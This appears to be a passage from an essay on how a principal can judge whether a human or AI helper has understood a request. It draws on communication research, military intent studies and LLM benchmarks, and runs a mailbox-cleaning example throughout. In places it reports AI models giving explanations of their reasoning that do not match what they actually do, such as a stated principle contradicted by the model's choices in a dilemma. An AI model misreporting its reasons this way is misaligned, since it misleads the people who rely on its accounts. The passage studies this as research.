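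Some misunderstandings become apparent in the next turn. In another recorded conversation, someone asks who evaluates a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. The questioner objects that they were asking who decides the asking price. They could correct the misunderstanding because the two readings of "evaluates" lead to different answers. By contrast, when the nephew is asked to clear out old mail, his early replies need not reveal that he would throw away the tax records. He could ask for the password, start work and agree with everything his aunt says before their different understandings of the request matter.

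Grounding theory explains how two people come to believe that one has understood the other, but they can both be wrong. The criterion also depends on what the speaker thinks is at stake. The woman will not seek more evidence about tax records if it never occurs to her that anyone might delete them.

### Agreeing, understanding and feeling understood

In *Interpersonal Perception* (1966), R. D. Laing, Herbert Phillipson and A. R. Lee developed a method for separating what two people believe about each other from what is true. They used it with married couples, asking each partner for their own view on each issue, their guess at the other's view, and their guess at what the other would say their view was. Comparing the answers shows where the partners agree and where they mistakenly think they agree.

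Here is how the woman and her nephew might answer about some old messages from her former colleagues:

| Question | The woman | Her nephew |
|---|---|---|
| What do I want done with them? | Keep | Delete |
| What does the other person want? | Keep | Keep |
| What does the other person think I want? | Keep | Keep |

The two disagree because she would keep the messages and he would delete them. He still understands her, because he correctly guesses what she wants, but she does not understand him. She feels understood because she thinks, correctly, that he knows what she wants. He does not feel understood, because he believes she thinks he wants to keep the messages.

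A principal needs a helper who understands and complies, but the helper doesn't have to agree. The nephew can think the messages worthless and still keep them for her. The table also shows that her feeling of being understood is, by itself, weak evidence that he understood her. If he had wrongly guessed that she wanted to delete the messages, every answer in her column could stay the same, and she would feel just as well understood until she looked for them.

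Jack McLeod and Steven Chaffee (1973), in *Interpersonal Approaches to Communication Research*, used similar comparisons under the name *co-orientation*. They distinguished *agreement* between two people's views, *accuracy* in guessing the other's view, and *congruency* between a person's own view and their guess at the other's. The woman wrongly assumes that her nephew wants what she wants, so she has full congruency and no accuracy.

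On a yes-or-no question, any two of these measures determine the third. Someone who always assumes that other people share his preferences will be accurate exactly as often as they agree with him, so a high accuracy score can come from projection alone. To find out whether the nephew has learned anything about his aunt, a tester should ask about messages that he would treat differently from how she would if they were his own. For an AI system, the equivalent of the nephew's own view is whatever the system does when it knows nothing about the principal. A right answer is weak evidence of understanding when the principal's wishes match that default.

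### Speakers who think they have made themselves clear

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud and convey one meaning, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", where either the man or the woman could be on the bicycle. The speakers then estimated whether the listener had understood, and consistently overestimated how often they had succeeded.

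The usual explanation is that people who know what they mean find it hard to imagine not knowing it. A speaker who means that the man is on the bicycle "hears" a clear pause after "woman", but the listener doesn't. Knowing the meaning is not enough to produce the whole effect, though, because Keysar and Henly found that overhearers who had been told the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker had done. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, Keysar suggested that speakers have an illusion of control, like people who feel luckier with lottery numbers they picked themselves. Speakers still overestimated after being warned that the sentences were ambiguous. The error was smaller when the ambiguity was in a single word, perhaps because speakers realised that intonation could not resolve it.

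This suggests that someone writing instructions could ask a colleague who knows the purpose whether the instructions convey it. The colleague is in roughly the overhearer's position, because they know the purpose but did not write the text.

People overestimate how well they will be understood, especially in writing. Justin Kruger and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over E-Mail*, had people send each other sarcastic and serious statements by email or by voice. Both groups of senders expected receivers to tell sarcastic from serious about 78 percent of the time. Receivers did so 73 percent of the time by voice but only 56 percent by email, where guessing would have given 50 percent.

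*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) took measurements from both speakers and listeners. In 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, one person said twelve ambiguous phrases to the other. They sat back to back so that neither could see the other's face. Each phrase had four possible meanings. For example, "What have you been up to?" could be an ordinary question or a hint that the listener had been unfaithful. The speaker had to convey one randomly chosen meaning, and the experimenters paid both people for success.

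The listeners chose the right meaning 44 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Speakers thought the listeners had succeeded 70 percent of the time, and the listeners thought so 85 percent of the time. Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.17 for listeners and 0.23 for speakers.

These results give the weight of a listener's belief that he has understood. The odds that a listener had chosen correctly were 44 to 56 at the outset. When listeners believed they were right, they were wrong 54 percent of the time, so the odds were 46 to 54. Dividing the second odds by the first gives a weight of about 1.1. When speakers believed they had succeeded, they were wrong half the time, which gives a weight of about 1.3. Even when speaker and listener both believed it, they were wrong 48 percent of the time, which gives about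 1.4. All three weights are close to that of a pass on the easy mail test in the first section.

The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. These listeners identified 35 percent of the meanings, presumably from the tone of voice, but thought they had identified 65 percent. The Chinese speakers knew that the listeners did not speak the language, but still expected them to identify half of the meanings.

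The experiment leaves out much of what helps people understand each other in real life. Nobody could ask a question, and the random draw meant that the situation gave the listener no clue to the meaning. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* claims that its findings apply directly only to one-way messages such as emails and lectures, and less certainly to conversation. But it cites a study of hospital shift changes, in which doctors discussed their patients in person. For 60 percent of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify the piece of information that the departing intern considered most important. Both groups still rated the handover as good.

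Familiarity with a person or a language can make people overestimate understanding more. In experiments reported in *Closeness-Communication Bias*, Carter, Epley and colleagues found that people who tried to convey a meaning with ambiguous phrases overestimated their success more with friends and spouses than with strangers. The proposed reason is that people watch less carefully for differences in perspective with a friend than with a stranger. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found a similar effect for languages. Italian listeners overestimated their understanding more with Spanish than with a distant variety of Chinese, while Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more with the Chinese variety. The closer language made listeners more confident, which explained the larger overestimate.

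None of these experiments tested AI systems. If the pattern carries over, a principal would be most at risk of overestimating how well she has been understood when an assistant writes fluent, friendly prose in her own style. Such an assistant would seem closer to her than it is, so she would be less on her guard than with a clumsy one.

### Repeating and explaining

Some professions no longer let people rely on their impression that they have been understood, and require a check. In air traffic control, a pilot repeats the important parts of an instruction, such as the altitude and heading, in a *readback*, and the controller listens for mistakes. People do the same informally with numbers. In Clark and Schaefer's recordings, one person gives a book's reference number as "F six two", the other repeats it, and the first says yes.

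A readback is good at catching misheard words. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* describes how Y. Bassok spelled his surname over the phone to a travel agent. The agent said OK and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass, apparently because she heard the last two letters as the word "OK". If she had read the name back, he would have noticed the mistake.

Kim Cardosi's 1993 analysis of recorded radio traffic from American en route control centres found readback errors, in which a pilot repeats a message incorrectly, in fewer than one percent of messages. The procedure corrects these errors only if the controller notices them. The figure does not include cases in which a pilot repeated a message correctly but misunderstood it.

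The deadliest accident in aviation history included a misunderstanding of that sort. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM crew waiting on a foggy runway received the route to fly after take-off. The co-pilot read it back correctly and added that they were "now at take-off". The controller apparently took this to mean that the aircraft was waiting in position, but the captain was already accelerating without take-off clearance. The aircraft hit another one on the runway, and 583 people died. The readback confirmed the route, but the misunderstanding was about whether the crew had permission to take off.

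Doctors and nurses use a more thorough check called *teach-back*, in which they ask patients to explain in their own words what they will do at home. A patient who heard "two tablets twice a day" correctly may still plan to take two a day in all. An explanation would reveal this mistake even if the patient could repeat the phrase perfectly. Clinicians often skip this check. For *Closing the Loop*, Dean Schillinger and colleagues (2003) recorded visits between 38 doctors and 74 diabetic patients who had difficulty with medical information. The doctors checked patients' understanding of only 12 percent of the new concepts they introduced.

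Patients whose doctors did check were more likely to have better-than-average blood sugar control. This is weak evidence that teach-back improved their health, because the sample was small, doctors were not randomly assigned to use it, and doctors who check may also be better in other ways or have patients who are easier to talk to. The study is better evidence that doctors seldom find out what their patients have understood.

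Clark's book *Using Language* (1996) arranges what two people have to ground as a ladder. To carry out a joint project, they need to establish what the speaker means, and for that they need to establish what the speaker is presenting, such as the words. A readback checks the words, and a teach-back checks the meaning. Neither has to cover matters that the speaker never mentioned. The nephew could correctly explain that he will remove old advertisements and finished conversations, and his aunt could approve, without either of them thinking of a warranty that looks like an advertisement.

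### Orders that no longer fit the situation

Armies have a particular reason to care about what instructions leave unmentioned, because battles seldom follow the plan. Since 1982, US Army doctrine has called for commanders to state their *intent* along with their orders. This means stating the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer applies and they can't ask for new instructions. Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer and psychologist, tested whether this works. He reported the study in a book chapter with David Woods, *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000), and in his own article in the Army journal *Military Review* (2000).

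Four active-duty battalions took part, each with its commander and four company commanders. The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. They had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs, which they briefed back to their battalion commander. They believed they were in an order-writing exercise and did not know that the study was about intent.

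An investigator read all the orders and wrote two unforeseen situations for each battalion. In the first, something kept the company from completing its mission, but it could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the second, the company completed its mission with unexpected ease and had to decide what to do next. In both, the commander's statement of intent contained enough information to guide a decision.

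Each battalion commander first said what he would expect his company commanders to do in two situations. The sixteen company commanders then faced the same situations and reasoned aloud on video, which produced 32 episodes. The battalion commanders watched the videos and judged whether each response matched their intent. Former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers.

The battalion commanders counted 17 of the 32 responses as matches, or 53 percent. Shattuck and Woods found that six of these were not true matches. In three, the company commander had misread the available information and chose the expected action by coincidence. In the other three, the action differed substantially from the one the battalion commander had described, but he accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 responses matched, or 34 percent.

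The coincidences were discovered only because the officers had reasoned aloud. A test that recorded only their decisions would have counted all three as successes. In the other three cases the judge was lenient, much like the charitable interpreter in the previous section. If we count the 11 matches as the cases of understanding, 6 of the remaining 21 passed anyway, which is a guess rate of about 0.29. A battalion commander's approval then has a weight of at most 3.5.

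Those 11 may not be the only cases of understanding, because officers failed to match their commander for several reasons. Most of them did not refer to his statement of intent. Some held rigidly to their assigned mission after an event elsewhere had put the larger goal at risk, which looks like a failure to grasp the purpose. One chose a manoeuvre he did not have time for, but he may have understood the intent and misjudged the distances. A few did nothing because they wanted more information. The 34 percent therefore measures how often an officer and his commander chose the same action, and the share who understood could be somewhat higher.

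The figure is also uncertain. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20 and 52 percent, and they were not independent, since each officer contributed two and each battalion eight. Shattuck also didn't test a group that skipped the briefing back, so the study can't show how much the briefing helped. It does show that a briefing back can leave many differences undiscovered. The detailed plans that the officers had presented to their commander covered only foreseen events.

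According to *Military Review*, the company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not match them noticeably more often. With sixteen officers, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Long acquaintance may also have led some commanders to explain their intentions less carefully, as the experiments with friends and spouses suggest.

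The orders were partly at fault. Shattuck and Woods observed that statements of intent often described one method in detail, which didn't help subordinates find another when something unexpected made that method unworkable. *Military Review* gives the example of a brigade commander whose long written statement told each unit what to do. When a subordinate later asked him to clarify a mission, he replied, somewhat annoyed, that if the man didn't get it right, another task force would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this reply was a clearer statement of intent than the written one.

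Shattuck and Woods recommend checking subordinates' understanding by applying the intent to hypothetical situations. Shattuck's two kinds of situation also work for the mailbox example. In the first, the mail program won't delete anything, so the woman's helper has to find another way to free space. In the second, deleting the advertisements alone frees all the space she needs. A helper who has understood the purpose would then stop or ask about the finished conversations, while one who has learned only the method would go on deleting. Asking the helpers to repeat or explain her request would not have revealed this difference, because both could have used the same words.

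The Army later turned this idea into a tool, a folding card that Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani described in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (2014). The card helps a commander invent a scenario, vary it with "what if" questions and discuss the answers with subordinates. It is meant to address *implicit* intent, the expectations and limits that a commander's formal statement leaves out. The researchers tested it with 166 soldiers in 49 teams and reported that the teams' shared interpretation of their commander's intent improved after two hours of use.

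While developing the card, they noticed that many commanders went from one "what if" question to the next without asking why a subordinate had answered as he did. Some of the right answers collected this way could be coincidences, like the three in Shattuck's study. The card's instructions are therefore to ask one question at a time and go through the reasoning behind each answer.

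## Evidence from restatements and explanations

Teach-back works with patients because someone who has misunderstood a prescription usually can't explain it correctly. Suppose the woman asks her assistant to explain her request in its own words. It replies that her account is nearly full, that it will free space by deleting advertisements and finished conversations from more than two years ago, and that it will keep anything personal or official. If her nephew had said this, she might reasonably let him start. How much she can trust the same reply from the assistant depends on how often an assistant that had misunderstood her would also give it.

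A restatement can expose a misunderstanding. If an assistant says it will move everything to an archive folder, and that would not serve the purpose of the request, its principal knows it has misunderstood. A correct restatement is harder to assess as evidence of understanding.

### Feeling understood by a machine

When people seek emotional support, language models almost always restate what they have been told. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, divided supportive replies into ten tactics, such as giving advice, validating feelings and paraphrasing. In one study, three models and a group of human writers with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts. The models paraphrased the post in 97 to 100 percent of their replies, and the human writers in 91 percent. Newer models paraphrased in at least 95 percent of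 their replies to 1,000 posts. In the study of 101 posts, though, only 1 to 11 percent of the models' replies contained a question meant to improve their understanding.

The replies also tended to alternate paraphrase with reassurance, then move on to advice, information and more paraphrase. In the smaller study, 88 to 92 percent of the models' replies followed this order, but only 61 percent of the human replies did.

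If a system paraphrases nearly everything it reads, the fact that it paraphrased a request is almost no evidence that it understood what the principal intends. Only the content of the paraphrase can provide useful evidence.

Independent raters still gave the models' replies higher average empathy scores (4.14 to 4.20) than the human replies (3.71). Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), whose study Gueorguieva and colleagues summarise, found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but that people rated a reply lower when they believed an AI had written it. Changing the label on a reply does not change what its writer understood, so the feeling of being understood must depend partly on things other than the writer's understanding.

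The raters who scored the replies had not written the posts, so their scores don't show whether the replies got the writers' situations right. The co-orientation studies in the previous section showed that a person can feel understood when the other party has guessed wrongly. As an invented example, suppose the woman feels understood after 90 percent of replies from an assistant that has understood her and 80 percent of replies from one that hasn't. Feeling understood then has a weight of about 1.1. She should take feeling misunderstood more seriously, because it has a weight of 0.5, which halves the odds that the assistant has understood her.

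### Potemkin understanding

An accurate explanation seems like better evidence of understanding than a pleasant reply. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that an explanation is good evidence of what a person understands because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. Asking them for the definition is therefore enough to find the mistake.

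Their formal version starts with the set *X* of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to every other string. One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have, and *F*ₗ the set that language models can have. A *keystone set* is a smallest set of strings *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f\** on all of *S* equals *f\**. No human who misunderstands the concept gets the whole set right, so the guess rate for people is zero by definition.

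The definition doesn't guarantee that keystone questions work for models. If *F*ₗ contains misunderstandings that no human has, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages in the Potemkin story. They conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, though it would be enough for every misunderstanding a model could have to be one that people could have too.

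If the woman's nephew explains that personal letters must stay, he will almost certainly recognise a letter from his own grandfather as personal. But an AI assistant might give the same explanation and then delete the letter because its subject line mentions an invoice.

To measure how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers graded the definitions. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

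- *Classifying.* The model said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias.
- *Generating.* The model wrote an instance under constraints, for example one that involves friendship, uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
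- *Editing.* The model changed an instance so that it did or did not fit the concept, for example by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. When they then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they misjudged about 27 percent of the examples in classifying and failed about 40 percent of the time in both generating and editing. The *potemkin rate*, which measures these failures, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The researchers doubled the error rate for classifying so that pure guessing, which is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question, would score 1.

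Almost every model defined almost every concept correctly, so a correct definition does little to distinguish models that understood a concept from those that didn't. The share of correct definitions was 0.942. By Bayes's theorem, learning that a definition is correct can therefore multiply the probability of understanding by at most 1/0.942, or about 1.06, whatever standard of understanding one chooses. For example, it could raise an estimate of 0.60 to at most 0.64.

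In another test, a model wrote something that was, or deliberately was not, an instance of a concept, then had to classify it in a separate query. On average, models contradicted themselves in 11 percent of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32 percent, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in fewer than 2 percent. DeepSeek-R1 was also consistent, contradicting itself in only 2 percent of cases, but it misjudged about 24 percent of the examples in the main experiment and got 52 percent of the edits wrong. An assistant could likewise be perfectly consistent in sorting messages it had invented while following a rule the woman never wanted.

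### Objections to the potemkin experiment

The most serious objection is that a correct definition doesn't reliably show understanding in people either, since students memorise definitions for exams and then can't use them. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, but they reply that the models made mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that it didn't. This example is persuasive, but it doesn't show how often people would fail the other tasks.

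The experiment shows that these models often explained concepts they could not use reliably, which is what matters most to a principal deciding how much to trust an explanation. It had no human comparison, so it does not establish that models misunderstand in ways that people never do.

Some of the failures may also be slips, since a model can know what a haiku is and still miscount the syllables. The labels for the psychological biases can be disputed too, because whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion.

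Another objection is that a single definition is too small a test, since people would also want to see a student apply a formula a few times. The researchers therefore simulated larger keystone sets, which also required several correct classifications, and found only modest gains. But their measure of success was strict, because a model had to answer ten further questions correctly. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

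### Newer models

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and no one appears to have published results from the same benchmark for 2026 models. Current systems may do much better on the same concepts. Related experiments on newer models still find gaps between explaining a concept and using it, although the gaps vary widely in size.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise a character's mental state with how well they answer applied questions, which depend on that state, such as what the character will do. On the SimpleToM test, the models scored 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the applied questions. A Llama model recognised 99.4 percent of the mental states but answered only 27.5 percent of the applied questions correctly. On another test, OpenToM, the gap was never larger than 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen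 model did slightly better at applying than at recognising. A tester therefore can't assume that a gap measured on one task will be the same on another.

In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), models had to explain how a piece of background information should affect a forecast, and then make the forecast. The best two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave both an accurate explanation and an improved forecast in 75 percent of cases. Larger models gave far fewer wrong explanations, but they still often failed to improve the forecast after explaining correctly. Some of those failures may come from limited forecasting ability, since a system can understand that a heatwave raises electricity demand without being able to say by how much. *CORE* (2025) reports a similar gap in mathematics, where models that had just failed an exercise could usually still recite the definition of the concept behind it.

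If explanations improve faster than performance, a correct explanation becomes weaker evidence of understanding over time, because systems that fail can explain themselves nearly as well as those that succeed.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) shows a further problem. It asked models to judge definitions that were missing an essential part. One definition described a standby element that takes over after a failure, but left out that the failure must be in a primary element. GPT-5.2 restored the missing part in its own paraphrase and then accepted the incomplete definition as correct. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with a definition from computer memory management.

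The woman wants her assistant to fill in what she leaves out, but it may do so with what most people would want. Its restatement then looks complete even though she supplied only part of it. If it says it will keep "important documents", she may think this includes her father's letters, while the assistant means contracts and invoices. She could ask it to list what she said separately from what it assumed, which would at least draw her attention to the assumptions.

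### Reasons given on request

She can also ask the assistant why it made a choice. A reason is testable because it implies something about other cases. If the assistant says it kept a receipt because it matters for her taxes, it should be willing to delete a similar receipt that doesn't. (The reasoning that some models write before they answer is a different kind of evidence, which a later section covers.)

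Researchers call a test of this kind *counterfactual simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase version. An observer sees a model's answer in one case and predicts its answer in an altered case. The observer then reads the model's explanation and predicts again. If the second prediction is better, the explanation gave information about how the model reaches its answers.

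Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from existing datasets on health, business, income and moral dilemmas. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, for example, and the altered case would be another patient who differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

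(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of observers' errors that explanations remove. If observers are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. In the experiment, it ranged from 11 to 37 percent across models and was about a third for the best ones. By topic, it was largest for predictions about diabetes, at 43 percent, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6 percent.

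Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, saying it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. It sacrificed the men both times, although its stated principle implied continuing straight in both cases.

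Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanation gave a larger gain, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points out of 30 to 36. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But around nine tenths of the gain came from information that another model could have supplied after seeing only the question and the answer, so an observer mostly learns from such an explanation what a sensible reason for the answer would be.

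In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used both human users and language models as observers. Mayne and colleagues describe these results as positive too.

Experiments from later in 2026 are less encouraging. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models acting as observers predicted a classifier's answers mostly by solving the task themselves. On several datasets, the observers scored above 70 percent with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, and adding explanations changed little. When the researchers replaced the category names with neutral labels, the most successful "explanation" simply revealed which label stood for which category. Mayne and colleagues guard against part of this problem by subtracting the accuracy without explanations, but good explanations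 will still appear useless if the observer ignores them.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for surprising behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30 attempts, so the names had misled the model. In tests on cases like this, three tools that read a model's internal activations did not help an observer predict what a change to the prompt would do. Training a model to predict how such changes would affect its own behaviour worked well, including on kinds of prompt it had not seen. Training it to give better explanations had mixed results.

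Odd behaviour of this kind is probably a harder test of stated reasons than the patients in Mayne and colleagues' experiment. A model that judges a patient by age and cholesterol can give the ordinary reasons and usually be right, but the ordinary reasons are wrong when a model does something odd, which is when a principal most needs the true ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single explanation is a small sample.

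Even an explanation that predicts behaviour perfectly shows only what the system will do, so the woman still has to compare the assistant's reason with her own wishes. Stated reasons are more useful for finding misunderstandings than for ruling them out. For example, if the assistant correctly says that it keeps anything that sounds official, she learns that it has misunderstood her.

### An exam with unforeseen questions

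The tests so far let a system succeed with material it could have prepared in advance. In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved the result about planners and reward functions, suggested a way to prevent this. His concern was the reverse of the woman's, since he wanted an AI system to give a human real understanding of something the system had worked out. After the system briefs the human, the human must answer one question drawn at random from an enormous pool, and the system is rewarded only if the answer is right. Because the system doesn't know the question in advance and the pool is too large to memorise, its best strategy is to make the human understand.

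Armstrong added several safeguards. A second AI system phrases the questions so that the human can understand them, and since it has no access to the answers, it can't reveal them. Before the briefing, "yes" and "no" seemed about equally likely for each question, and the pool also contains each question's negation, so always answering "no" is right only half the time. To save effort, the exam takes place only occasionally and without warning.

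The same design works with the roles reversed. The woman briefs the assistant, and the assistant answers questions about messages that neither of them has discussed. Armstrong's safeguards have equivalents here. Someone who doesn't know her answers should word the questions, because "Should you keep her tax records?" gives the answer away. The questions should also be chosen so that an assistant without her briefing would be right only half the time. Otherwise an assistant could pass using general knowledge about what people keep.

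With a guess rate of 0.5 and a slip rate of 0.05, one correct answer has a weight of 1.9, and ten correct answers to independent questions have a combined weight of about 600. This is far stronger evidence than any restatement gives, but it would be much weaker if a single shortcut could answer many of the questions.

Readers of Armstrong's proposal raised two relevant objections. The first was that questions chosen to cover everything may miss what matters most to a human. In the mailbox from the first section, only 50 of 40,000 messages were tax records or letters from the woman's father. A random sample of 100 messages would have only about a 12 percent chance of including any of them, so she should choose more of the questions from areas where a mistake would do harm. The second objection was that a briefing might be a compressed table of answers. Armstrong relied partly on the limits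 of human memory to prevent this. A machine has far more memory, so when the assistant takes the exam, only the size and novelty of the question pool protect against it.

### Probing where understanding breaks down

An exam yields a score, but a principal may also want to know what the assistant has got wrong. In *Understanding Is a Process*, Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) describe understanding as a continuing activity of acquiring, connecting and using knowledge, which can succeed in some respects and fail in others, rather than something a system simply has or lacks. They think no single test can show that one agent understands another, so they propose a series of probes in ordinary language, much as a teacher asks a student who gave a wrong answer to show the working.

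Suppose the assistant says it would delete the old shop message containing the refrigerator warranty, and the tester asks what the message is. If the assistant calls it an advertisement for kitchen goods, it has probably overlooked the warranty, and the tester can point to the paragraph and ask again. If it mentions the warranty but assumes the woman no longer has the refrigerator, it lacks a fact about her life. If it knows she still owns the refrigerator but would delete the message anyway because it considers old shop mail clutter, it has misunderstood what she wants. On a plain exam, all three would count as the same wrong answer, although she would need to do something different about each.

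Blaha and colleagues go further and claim that only probes in natural language can establish whether an artificial system understands. The potemkin experiments make this hard to accept, because the models often explained concepts better than they applied them. A tester can avoid relying on what the system says about itself by changing the case, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the parameter names. For example, the tester could move the warranty to the top of the message, or replace the shop's name with that of the woman's bank, and see whether the answer changes.

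These questions also teach the assistant that warranties matter to her, so the tester then needs a new case that depends on the same purpose but looks different, such as a concert programme with the only copy of a friend's new address written on it.

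## Evidence from the questions a system asks

In the tests described so far, the system answers questions. An assistant can also ask them, and its questions show its principal which interpretations it still considers possible. Suppose the woman's assistant asks whether any of her old shop emails contain something she still needs, such as a warranty. It evidently doesn't know the answer, but it has thought of a way deleting advertisements could go wrong. If it instead asks whether to delete or archive the old messages, it hasn't worked out that she needs space, because archiving would free none.

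A question can therefore be evidence for or against understanding. Suppose, with invented rates, that 30 percent of assistants that have understood what she wants to keep ask about warranties, and 5 percent of those that haven't understood ask the same thing. That question has a weight of 30/5, or 6. If 5 percent of assistants that have understood ask whether to delete or archive, and 40 percent of those that haven't do, that question has a weight of 5/40, or 1/8. "Is there anything else I should know?" has a weight close to 1, because an assistant could ask it about any request without having read it.

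### How much an answer can tell

In information theory, *entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. It is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th interpretation. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer.

Suppose the assistant considers four readings of the woman's request equally likely: delete the advertisements, delete the advertisements and the finished conversations, archive the advertisements, or archive both. The entropy over these readings is 2 bits. Either answer to the question "Delete or archive?" leaves two equally likely readings, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the question yields 1 bit of information.

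"Shall I delete the advertisements and leave everything else?" separates one of the four readings from the other three. She says yes with probability 1/4, which leaves no uncertainty. She says no with probability 3/4, which leaves three readings, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. On average, about 1.19 of the original 2 bits remain, so the question provides about 0.81 bits of information. Mistaken answers reduce the information a question provides. If she misreads "Delete or archive?" and gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the information it provides falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

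BED-LLM, a method described in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), chooses questions on this principle by treating clarification as the design of an experiment. It tracks uncertainty over candidate interpretations and picks the question with the most expected information for the decision it has to make. Given the two questions above, it would ask whether to delete or archive.

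This calculation uses the asker's own probabilities. An assistant that has realised that the woman needs space has already ruled out both archiving readings, so it would gain nothing by asking about them. If she knows that her assistant picks questions by their expected gain, she can infer from a question which beliefs made it worth asking. This inference is weaker for an ordinary language model, which may ask a question just because people often ask it after similar requests.

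The calculation also covers only the interpretations the assistant has thought of. If none of them involves letters from her father, asking about letters has no expected gain. The assistant can then resolve all the uncertainty it knows about and still delete the letters.

Information is also not always useful. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, value a question by how much better the outcome will be for the user:

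V(a | h) = E[max over y of E(U(y) | h, a, o)] − max over y of E(U(y) | h)

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is an outcome, and U(y) is its usefulness to the user. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the best it can expect without asking. In the paper's example, a user requests a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the assistant should probably ask about the table before the food.

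In the mailbox example, suppose the woman is equally likely to pick any of four names for a new folder but would be content with any of them. Asking her to choose yields 2 bits of information but doesn't improve the outcome. Suppose the assistant also sees a 5 percent chance that her old mail includes letters she would miss. Asking about them yields only about 0.29 bits, because she will probably say no. But say that losing the letters would do 100 units of harm, and keeping all the personal-looking mail would do 3 because of the space it takes up. Without asking, the assistant does best to keep all of that mail, which does 3 units of harm. If it asks, it has to keep the mail only when she says yes, so the average harm falls by 2.85 units to 0.15. An assistant that uses its questions on folder names may reduce its uncertainty efficiently and still have a poor idea of what matters to her.

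### How often language models ask

Early chat models hardly ever asked for clarification. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, GPT-3.5 received the preceding conversation and wrote its own version. The study then counted three acts that people use in grounding: asking for clarification, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what the other person said.

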